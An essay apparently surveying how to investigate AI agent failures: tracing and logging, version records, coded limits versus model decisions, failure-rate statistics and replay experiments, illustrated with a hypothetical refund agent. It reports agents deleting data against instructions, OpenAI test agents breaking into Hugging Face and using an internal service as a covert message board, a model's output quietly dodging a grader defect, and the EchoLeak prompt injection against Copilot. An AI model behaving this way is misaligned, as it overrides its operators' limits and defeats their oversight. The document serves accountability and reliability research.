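Many systems keep only a sample of their traces. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, certain details, such as the provider and model name, should be available at the start of a span so that a program can use them to decide whether to keep the span. Nothing in those details would mark the refund as worth keeping. If the shop keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the relevant one will be missing when an accountant notices the payment. Keeping every trace that contains an error wouldn't help,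 since all the tool calls succeeded. The content could still survive, because the conventions say that software that uploads content to separate storage should do so even for spans that the sampling leaves out.

The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there by 21 August. In December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. Version 1.37 had already renamed the important provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). A search for the new name will miss older records, so a log also needs to state which version of the format it uses.

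Even a log field with a stable name can mean different things for different providers. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text the server reuses from a cache, while Anthropic's count leaves it out. If a log omits the text itself, the token count may be the only clue to how much text the model received. A program that copies Anthropic's number without adding the cached tokens can make a long context look short.

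Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports every agent turn, model call and tool use. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for its own agents, including messages and user feedback. But the software can only record operations it can observe. Wang, who writes for a company selling gateways (programs that sit between a customer's software and its model providers), notes that a gateway misses any planning, document search or tool call that doesn't pass through it. Those steps need their own tracing code. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding this code to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project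 has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work.

### The refund in two logs

Suppose the shop was using tracing with the default settings when it paid the wrong refund. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, such data is meant to show which tools the agent called, how long the model requests took, how many tokens they used and where failures occurred. The middle column below shows this kind of log, and the right-hand column shows what a full log would add.

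| Step | Thin log | Added by a full log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call, 1,900 tokens in; order lookup, 0.1 seconds, success | The order number; the result "paid in full, 45 days ago" |
| 2 | Model call, 2,000 tokens in; policy search, 0.2 seconds, success | The query "refund policy"; the text of policy version 3 (60 days), score 0.91. Version 4 (30 days) scored 0.88, and the tool returns only one page |
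| 3 | Model call, 2,600 tokens in; refund, 0.4 seconds, success | The exact context, with version 3 and no other policy; the model's reasoning; the amount; a rule that allows refunds under $100 without approval |
| 4 | Model call, 2,700 tokens in; message to customer, 0.1 seconds, success | The text of the message |

The thin log would help explain a slow agent or a crashed tool. For the refund it is almost misleading, because every line shows a successful step. An investigator can see that the agent looked for a policy before it paid, and might reasonably conclude that the model read the 30-day rule and got the comparison wrong.

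| Question | Thin log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent pay, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Which policy did the model receive? | No answer | Version 3 |
| Did the model ignore the current policy? | No answer | No, it never received it |
| Did the agent have permission to pay? | No answer | Yes, without approval |
| Which step caused the failure? | No answer | Probably step 2, but this needs a judgement or a test |
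| Why did the model decide to pay? | No answer | Its stated reasoning, which may not be accurate |
| Will it happen again? | No answer | An estimate from other runs |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the shop keeps full logs of all its runs, it can search for every case in which the agent received version 3 after the policy changed and identify the other customers who got improper refunds. It can also estimate the failure rate. If 40 of 400 policy searches returned the old page, the rate is about 10%, plus or minus roughly three percentage points. New runs would test the current system rather than the one in use at the time.

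### Versions of the model and everything around it

A log entry is hard to interpret if nobody knows which version of the system produced it. The most familiar case is the model, since a request may name a product while the answer comes from a particular snapshot. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as its examples. If a program saves only the requested name, its logs won't show when the provider moved that name to a new snapshot.

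Sometimes the change is much larger. UiPath (2026), which makes software that companies use to build agents, announced in February that deployed agents using Claude Sonnet 3.5 would switch automatically to Sonnet 4.5. A customer's agent could have behaved differently in March even though nobody at the company had changed it. An automatic switch is arguably better for the customer than an agent that stops working, but the log has to show the date of the switch.

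Version records should cover the prompt too. Ezell and colleagues describe how the Grok chatbot began to raise claims about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. The records should also cover tool definitions, because a tool's description affects whether and how the model uses it. If someone changes "issues a refund" to "issues a refund to eligible customers", the agent may check eligibility more often, even though the program code hasn't changed.

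Search tools usually read an index, which is a processed copy of the documents. Suppose the shop corrects its refund page on Monday but doesn't rebuild the index until Thursday. On Wednesday an investigator would find the right policy in the knowledge base while the agent was still receiving the wrong one. Recording the index version explains the difference. The orchestration code needs a version record too, because it controls, for example, how many pages to keep and how often to retry a call. The serving configuration covers the hardware, number format and software that run the model. If the shop rents its model, only the provider can record this configuration.

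Recording which versions ran together is also important. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company later thought that several changes to the model's training had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together. Someone who examined the changes one at a time could have approved all of them.

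Good version records don't guarantee that the old version is still available. Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* on 30 October 2026 that it would remove a faster serving mode for Claude Opus 4.8 a month later. Requests for that mode have returned an error since its removal. An engineer investigating a run from October may know exactly which mode the run used but be unable to repeat it in that mode.

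### Six weeks of worse answers from Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September, attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models.

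The earliest bug started on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a Thai word could appear in an English answer. At about the same time, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs for the chips). The fault could remove the most probable token from consideration.

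On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the routing bug much worse. In the worst hour, two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some people had persistent problems while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It fixed the routing on 4 September and withdrew the last of the faulty token-selection code on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing bug began.

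Anthropic knew what it had deployed and when. What it lacked, by its own account, was a clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. A simplified calculation shows how much difference such a connection makes. Suppose that 10% of answers are normally bad, and that 50% are bad on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate rises from 10% to

$$0.992 \times 10\% + 0.008 \times 50\% = 10.32\%$$

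To detect a difference $d$ between two groups with an average failure rate of $p$, a common rule of thumb calls for about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases in each group. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing all requests before and after the bug would take about 140,000 graded answers from each period. If every record states which type of server handled the request, the comparison is between 50% and 10%, and 21 answers from each type are enough. A service would collect 21 misrouted requests among about 2,600 ordinary ones. The failure rates here are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them, because a rare fault almost vanishes in an average.

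Anthropic's customers had even less information. The bugs didn't involve the model weights, so a customer who recorded the snapshot version would presumably have seen the same identifier before, during and after the problem.

The compiler fault also shows how much harder diagnosis is when a change removes something that nobody knows is important. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related bug. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. That fault's effects depended on the batch size, which operations ran before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

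This case only partly supports the argument for fuller logs. Engineers lacked a link between records more than the records themselves. Privacy controls also restricted their access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and a longer log would not have changed that. Anthropic's tests had also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Most of the improvements the company promised were better tests and running them continuously on live systems, along with faster debugging tools.

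### Deciding which facts an investigation needs

Aviation investigators use standard lists of possible causes, from a pilot's slip to decisions by the airline's management. Ezell and colleagues adapt this idea to agents, using three groups of factors. System factors are part of the agent in every use: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code around the model). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a false web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted during the task. Ezell and colleagues use this last group to suggest hypotheses and don't assume that agents think as people do.

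The refund has a plausible factor in each group. The search tool returned a single page, which is a system factor. The outdated policy in the knowledge base is a contextual factor. If the page carried a date that the model overlooked, the model also made an error of observation. Each of these could lead to a different repair by a different person. The framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, so it fits poorly with the search for one decisive error step.

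The framework is useful in practice mainly because it links each group of factors to the evidence that would reveal it. User prompts, retrieved information and tool details help to identify contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, system documentation and change histories help to identify system factors. The model's reasoning, outputs and actions are relevant to all three groups, as are timestamps and identifiers. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature and seed if they aren't sensitive. Developers would keep the complete logs and share them with investigators on request, subject to privacy limits.

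Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public information shows that Copilot's filters caught neither the instructions nor the leak. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a request from the user, or recognized them as foreign and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might solve the first problem but would do little about the second. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and records of the defences and Microsoft's later patch to find out which happened.

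This single case illustrates what is missing, but it doesn't test whether the missing records would have settled the matter. The model's reasoning is the weakest item on the list because it may not be faithful, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. The framework also leaves open how an investigator should weigh several factors that were all present.

### What a complete log can settle

Full logs can be useful despite their size because nobody needs to read them from beginning to end. The shop's investigator has a specific question about one customer and one payment, and with good identifiers can go straight to a few entries. Some engineers object that full logs are too big to be useful, and CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the data from an AI coding agent as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and impossible to make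 sense of. Filtering reduces the volume, but nobody knows in advance which entries an investigator will need. A filter that removes the text of retrieved pages to save space would have removed the one fact that explains the refund.

A deeper objection is that logs record events, not causes. The full log shows that the model received a 60-day policy and then issued a refund, but not that the policy caused the refund. Perhaps the customer was so insistent that the agent would have issued it under any policy.

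The objection is correct, but a complete log still rules out many explanations. An outside event can affect a model's output only by changing the weights, the context, the decoding or the arithmetic. If the exact context at step 3 contains no 30-day policy, the model did not read that policy and disregard it, however likely that seemed from the thin log. If the model's output and the program's action match, the parser didn't turn a refusal into a payment. These conclusions don't require a theory of how language models work, but they do require a complete log, because a partial log can omit something the model read or the program did.

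The full log also supplies the context for a controlled re-run, in which an engineer changes only the policy or only the insistent message.

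## The case for explicit rules and measured failure rates

Repeatable runs and full logs are both meant to explain a single bad decision. Supporters of the third programme think this is usually the wrong aim. Even with an exact repeat and a complete log, the shop's payment would still depend on how a language model weighed some text, and nobody can read that process as a reason. Supporters would therefore write the payment decision as code instead of leaving it to the model. For work that has to stay with the model, such as understanding what the customer wants, they would measure how often the model gets it wrong and decide whether the shop can accept that error rate.

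### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The argument for readable rules predates language-model agents. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urged courts, hospitals and others to use interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, so people can see how it reaches its results.

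In the work Rudin criticizes, an "explanation" is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the two models agree on 90% of cases, a person given an explanation can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

Even a model that reproduces another model's results may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the simple model described a pattern in the scores, not how COMPAS calculates them.

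Many people accept black boxes because they expect readable models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about equally well. A long form also invites mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is

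$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task.

This argument applies directly to the refund limit, which can be checked by comparing two numbers. It applies much less to the rest of the agent's work, because nobody has a short list of rules for understanding a complaint or writing a program. Rudin grants that complex models have a large advantage with images, and the same is surely true of language. So the argument supports dividing the agent's job between code and model, but it doesn't show that the shop could do without the model.

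### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes two ways to make that division. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the path and calls the model at set points. In an agent, the model chooses its own path and tools. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job. Workflows are more predictable and suit well-defined tasks, while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

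One of Anthropic's workflow patterns would suit the shop. A model sorts incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and the program sends each kind to its own process. In another pattern, ordinary code checks the result of one model call before the next begins. The source code of such a program shows why it looked up the order before paying, and only what happens inside each model call stays obscure.

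A developer can also let the agent choose its own steps and put the restriction in a tool. Anthropic's coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it moved to another folder. The developers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the model then used it without errors. They fixed the problem without having to find out why the model made the mistakes.

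The restriction has to be in code because a rule in the prompt is only part of the text that influences the model's output. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who gave a coding agent its key constraints in capital letters. The agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives on the ninth day. In another case, a researcher asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages.

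### The refund with a coded limit

Suppose the shop moves its limit from the knowledge base into the refund tool:

```
age = today - order_date
if age <= 30 days:  pay the refund
otherwise:          refuse and offer a review by a human
```

The customer bought the item on 4 March and asks for a refund on 18 April. The tool calculates 45 days, compares this with the 30-day limit and refuses the refund, regardless of which policy page the search returns. This comparison fully explains the refusal, and the same rule applies to every customer. The customer can dispute the refusal by showing that the date is wrong or that the shop advertised a different limit. An engineer can check the boundary with two test cases, one at 30 days and one at 31.

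The code explains only what happens once `order_date` has a value. Suppose the model fills in the date from the conversation, and the customer has written "I bought it on 03/04". An American would read this as 4 March, but the model reads it as 3 April. The tool calculates 15 days and pays. The log accurately records why the tool made this wrong payment, but not why the model misread the date. The mistyped COMPAS forms caused a similar problem, because a correct calculation on a wrong entry still gives a wrong score.

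The shop can fix this particular fault by having the tool look up the date in the order database. The model still has to tell the tool which order the customer means, and it keeps other parts of the decision too:

| Part of the decision | Decided by | What an investigator can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Model | What the model read and answered |
| Which order does the customer mean? | Model | What the model read and answered |
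| How old is the order? | Code and database | Everything, if the database is right |
| Is it within the limit? | Code | Everything |
| Is the item faulty, so that the limit doesn't apply? | Model | What the model read and answered |

The last row is the hardest for supporters of explicit rules, because many policies contain words such as "faulty" or "reasonable" that nobody can fully define in advance. If the shop leaves out the exception, every decision has a clear reason, but the shop unfairly refuses some customers with broken goods. If it keeps the exception, the model again makes part of the decision.

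Checking each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose the tool allows refunds under $100 without approval, and the agent refunds the same $90 order three times. Each refund passes the check. A limit on the total refunded per order would prevent this, but only if someone thinks to add it. Huang argues that people authorize tasks while most controls approve single operations, so a record could show 47 approvals without indicating what they would lead to.

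Code can also be wrong. In 1991, a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery stopped it from intercepting a Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died (CNAS, 2026). CNAS, a US think tank, still considers testing and verification reasonably effective for conventional software, because engineers can trace its rules.

### How many runs a failure rate needs

The parts of a task left to the model need measured failure rates. Huo and colleagues write that an agent's correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", since the same request can lead to several acceptable answers. They add that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Elementary probability helps answer that question.

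*Pass@k vs Pass^k* explains two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.99999999 chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) and a $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) objects to the popularity of pass@k. That measure makes sense when something can pick out the good attempt, as a test suite can for code. But if eight customers send the shop the same request, each gets one attempt, and the shop needs all eight to be right.

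An average success rate can hide this difference. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success on every task. Both average 90%, but over eight attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and the second on about 43%. The first is also much easier to manage, because the shop can find the tasks it fails and give them to a human.

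Rare failures take many runs to find. If an agent fails with probability $f$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

If a request fails 0.5% of the time, an investigator needs 598 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Five runs give only a 2.5% chance.

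The same formula shows what a clean series of runs establishes. After $n$ runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a series without failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
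| 598 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble live use. Running one request 598 times measures the failure rate for only that request, and the figures go out of date when the model or the prompt changes.

Testing can't in practice establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite US aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The programme therefore needs both measurement and explicit rules. Measurement works for fairly common, tolerable mistakes, but a shop that can't tolerate a certain kind of payment even once needs code that blocks it.

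### What reliability research has found

Rabanser and colleagues take their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers look at how a system fails as well as how often. They define twelve measures in four groups. One of them, outcome consistency, starts from the share of runs $\hat{p}$ in which an agent succeeds at a task and averages

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. That task scores 0.04.

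| Group | What it measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Agents chose similar actions but in different orders; their costs varied widely, especially on general tasks |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models coped with faults and new formats; rewording hurt some much more than others |
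| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success and separates good runs from bad | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on general tasks were no better at spotting which runs had failed |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results | The newest models broke fewer rules; serious violations were rare |

The 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempted 26 airline service tasks and 165 general tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and files. Accuracy rose steadily over that period. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

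Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. This gives reason to doubt that better models will eliminate inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but no model they tested was close to that.

The evidence so far covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Five runs per task are enough to distinguish a reliable agent from an erratic one, but they would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 200 runs. The findings are stronger evidence for measuring reliability separately from accuracy than for any particular score.

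A failure rate also depends on the whole test set-up, not just the model. In one programming task, Anthropic found that some models began by installing a large set of standard software. This worked with generous memory limits, but with tight ones the installation ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Models that used only the basic tools could avoid this problem, so changing the memory limit changed which models appeared competent.

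Rates can also mislead if nobody reads the runs behind them. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a substantial improvement in a new model when he opened the transcripts. The model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the testing software. Once he repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

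Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot phase, and higher scores for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it issues refunds to customers without review.

### Accountability without explaining the model

Explaining a model's behaviour may even help the company that deployed it. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform millions of software developers use. Much of the public discussion was about why the agents had "gone rogue". The paper warns that investigations which start from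 the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

The argument starts with a timeline of what people at OpenAI knew and decided. On 26 May, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and did not stop the agent. On 27 June, an alert led researchers to discover that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, and staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to that service. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the test on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

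Every entry describes a decision that people can judge without a theory of language models. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, adds that the people leading the July response didn't know about the message board, which is a failure of communication between teams. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, similarly criticize a United Nations panel for treating the incident mainly as a problem with the model. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape a negligence claim just because the path from their system to the injury was new or obscure.

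At least one tribunal has reasoned this way. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages. The airline's responsibility didn't depend on why the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

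### Why the particular case still matters

The tribunal did need to know what the chatbot had told this customer, and a failure rate could not have shown that. Suppose the shop wrongly refuses 0.5% of valid refund requests. That figure may help a regulator, but a customer who was refused wants to know whether her refusal was a mistake. A court has to decide what happened to her and whether the shop's conduct caused her loss. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

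The accountability argument itself relies on facts about one case. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline comes mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures, and they suspect the public record is incomplete. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the campaign group Public Citizen wants Congress to obtain all the incident reports and technical findings. Despite their criticism, Tucker and colleagues agree that a detailed autopsy of such incidents is valuable.

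Supporters of rules and rates can accept most of this. They can ask for a full record of what happened and still doubt that anyone needs to know why the model chose as it did. This is reasonable when the question is who should pay. But studying the model can also reveal how the company's decisions may have contributed to the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its own training may have played a part in the agents' behaviour. Training is a management decision too, and investigators who ignored the model might have missed its role.

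Engineers have the most practical reason to look at individual cases. Suppose 10% of the shop's refunds are wrong. The cause could be an outdated policy page, which someone can delete in a minute, or a model that misreads dates, which requires a different tool. The failure rate is the same either way, so the engineer has to examine individual failures to know which repair to make.

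## Whether re-running a failure can show its cause

If an engineer runs the refund agent again from the start, it may not receive the outdated page. A replay avoids this by giving the agent the recorded results of its earlier steps, up to a step the engineer chooses. From there the agent runs live, either unchanged or with one deliberate change. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software by recording and replaying it, and since late 2025 several research groups have adapted the method to agents.

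### How a replay works

Luan, Yu and colleagues (*Repair or Resample?*, 2026) built SymTrace, a replay system for programs in which several agents work together. During the original run, SymTrace intercepts every request to the model or a tool and saves the request, the result and their place in the sequence. It also saves the task, the starting state and the settings.

To replay the run, an engineer restarts the agent program from the same starting state. SymTrace compares each request the program makes with the corresponding recorded one. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result without calling the model or the tool, and the program processes that result as it did before and makes its next request. If they don't match, SymTrace stops the replay and reports where the difference occurred. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction to the model's context, and from then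 on every request goes to the live model and tools.

A replay of the refund up to step 3 would return the recorded order, query and outdated page, then let the live model decide whether to pay. This works only if the program's code behaves the same way given the same results, and if the log includes every outside input that affected the run. A program that reads the clock without logging the time could take a different path.

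Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures by running three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, using a DeepSeek model at temperature zero. They tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task, and three times by replaying the run up to the step where human annotators had located the error.

| | Full rerun | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the same failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
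| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

A language model judged whether each failure was the same as the original. An audit confirmed errors in about 3% of its judgments and left roughly another 4% uncertain.

The replay reproduced the recorded steps exactly every time, but almost a fifth of the attempts did not reproduce the failure. One reason is that the error often came early. In 71% of the cases, the replay covered only two or three recorded events before the model was live again. Replay beat a full rerun by about 10 percentage points in those cases, and by about 26 points when it covered at least nine events. Another reason is that conditions outside the agent changed. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay because it had received too many requests.

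### Repaired or merely resampled

A successful run after the engineer changes something doesn't show that the change fixed the fault, because the random choices also changed. If the agent would have refused the refund in 30% of reruns anyway, an engineer who edits an irrelevant sentence in the instructions has a 30% chance of seeing an apparent repair. Over three attempts, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 66%.

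Luan and colleagues tested how often re-running a failed task fixes it. Running the whole task up to three more times, with no guidance, fixed 6.90% of the 536 failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer first fixed 4.29%, and criticism from a separate agent fixed 3.73%, so feedback had no visible advantage over plain repetition. When the researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

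One of the apparent repairs was clearly luck. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages the agents extracted didn't contain the data. In one rerun, the agents answered 30% and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer.

Targeted changes worked much better than untargeted ones. Luan and colleagues' SymTrace used fixed rules and a language model to look for symptoms, such as an action repeated without progress. It then replayed the run up to the suspicious step and added an instruction suited to the symptom. This repaired 20.15% of the failures with one attempt each. Intervening at a random step without such evidence repaired 3.73%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.31%.

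So one extra draw from somewhere in the run is unlikely to explain the 20%. But the targeted method differed from the random one in both the step it chose and the advice it gave, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing whether the advice mattered would require replaying the same suspicious step without it. *CausalFlow* (2026) also reports that changing individual steps repaired many failures without regenerating the whole run.

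### A control arm for the refund

Adding a control arm, as in a drug trial, lets the shop tell whether a change fixed the failure or the agent succeeded by chance. The investigator suspects the outdated policy page, so both arms replay the run up to the search at step 2. In the changed arm, the search returns the current page with the 30-day limit. In the control arm, it returns the outdated page, as it did originally. The agent then continues live, 20 times in each arm, with a copy of the payment system that moves no money. A run counts as correct if the agent doesn't pay.

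Some runs in the control arm may be correct, for example because the date on the old page sometimes leads the model to search again. The table gives four possible results and, for each, the probability of a gap between the arms at least as large, in either direction, if the page made no difference (Fisher's exact test).

| Correct with the current page | Correct with the original page | Difference | Probability by chance |
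|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 75 points | 0.0003% |
| 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 35 points | 4% |
| 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 30 points | 8% |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 points | 100% |

The top row is strong evidence that the page mattered, although 20 runs don't measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 46 to 87 points. With three correct runs in the control arm, the changed arm needs at least ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the bottom row, the changed arm does as well as in the top row, but the control does equally well. In that case the original refund was mostly due to chance, and an engineer who had run only the changed arm would have wrongly blamed the page.

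That threshold assumes the investigator tests one suspicion. Someone who tries ten irrelevant changes has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the threshold. The shop can also add a third arm in which the search returns a reworded page that still allows 60 days. If this stops the refund too, the model was reacting to any change in its context, and the limit wasn't the cause. If the server can repeat a run exactly from its seed, the investigator should use the same 20 seeds in every arm.

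When the repair is ordinary code, developers may not need repeated runs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a system that returns the recorded model output but runs the new version of a tool live. In one of their six test incidents, an agent took the refund amount from the order number. The replayed request fails the test with the old tool and passes once the tool caps the refund amount. The developer can repeat this test after every change to the program without calling a model. However, the test incidents used simulated models, and each recording covers only one input. A passing test shows that the new code blocks that request, but the model could still make a different bad one.

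### How DoVer and ReplayRCA test a repair

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every diagnosis as a hypothesis that needs a test. The system divides a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes a faulty step and edits either the plan or the instruction a coordinating agent gave another agent. The system then restores the state just before the original plan or instruction and runs the edited version three times.

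If at least two of the three runs succeed, DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated. If the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little or no extra progress, it counts the hypothesis as refuted. In one refuted case, the proposed repair was to have an agent open a file that it had already opened. Most other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so, and scrolled down a single screen instead. Inconclusive cases made up 29% to 67% of the total, depending on the tasks.

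Edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on two harder sets of tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. DoVer also distinguishes edits that didn't help from edits the agents never carried out, which is an advance over counting successes. But Ma and colleagues don't describe any control runs that replay the original message. An agent that would succeed 30% of the time without any edit has a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two runs out of three, and DoVer would then validate a diagnosis that might be wrong.

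Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the missing control. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent may, for example, have to find the current compensation policy when an outdated one is also on file. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The program rebuilds the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result is identical. Then the original agent continues five times after the replacement and five times after its own action $a_t$. The score is

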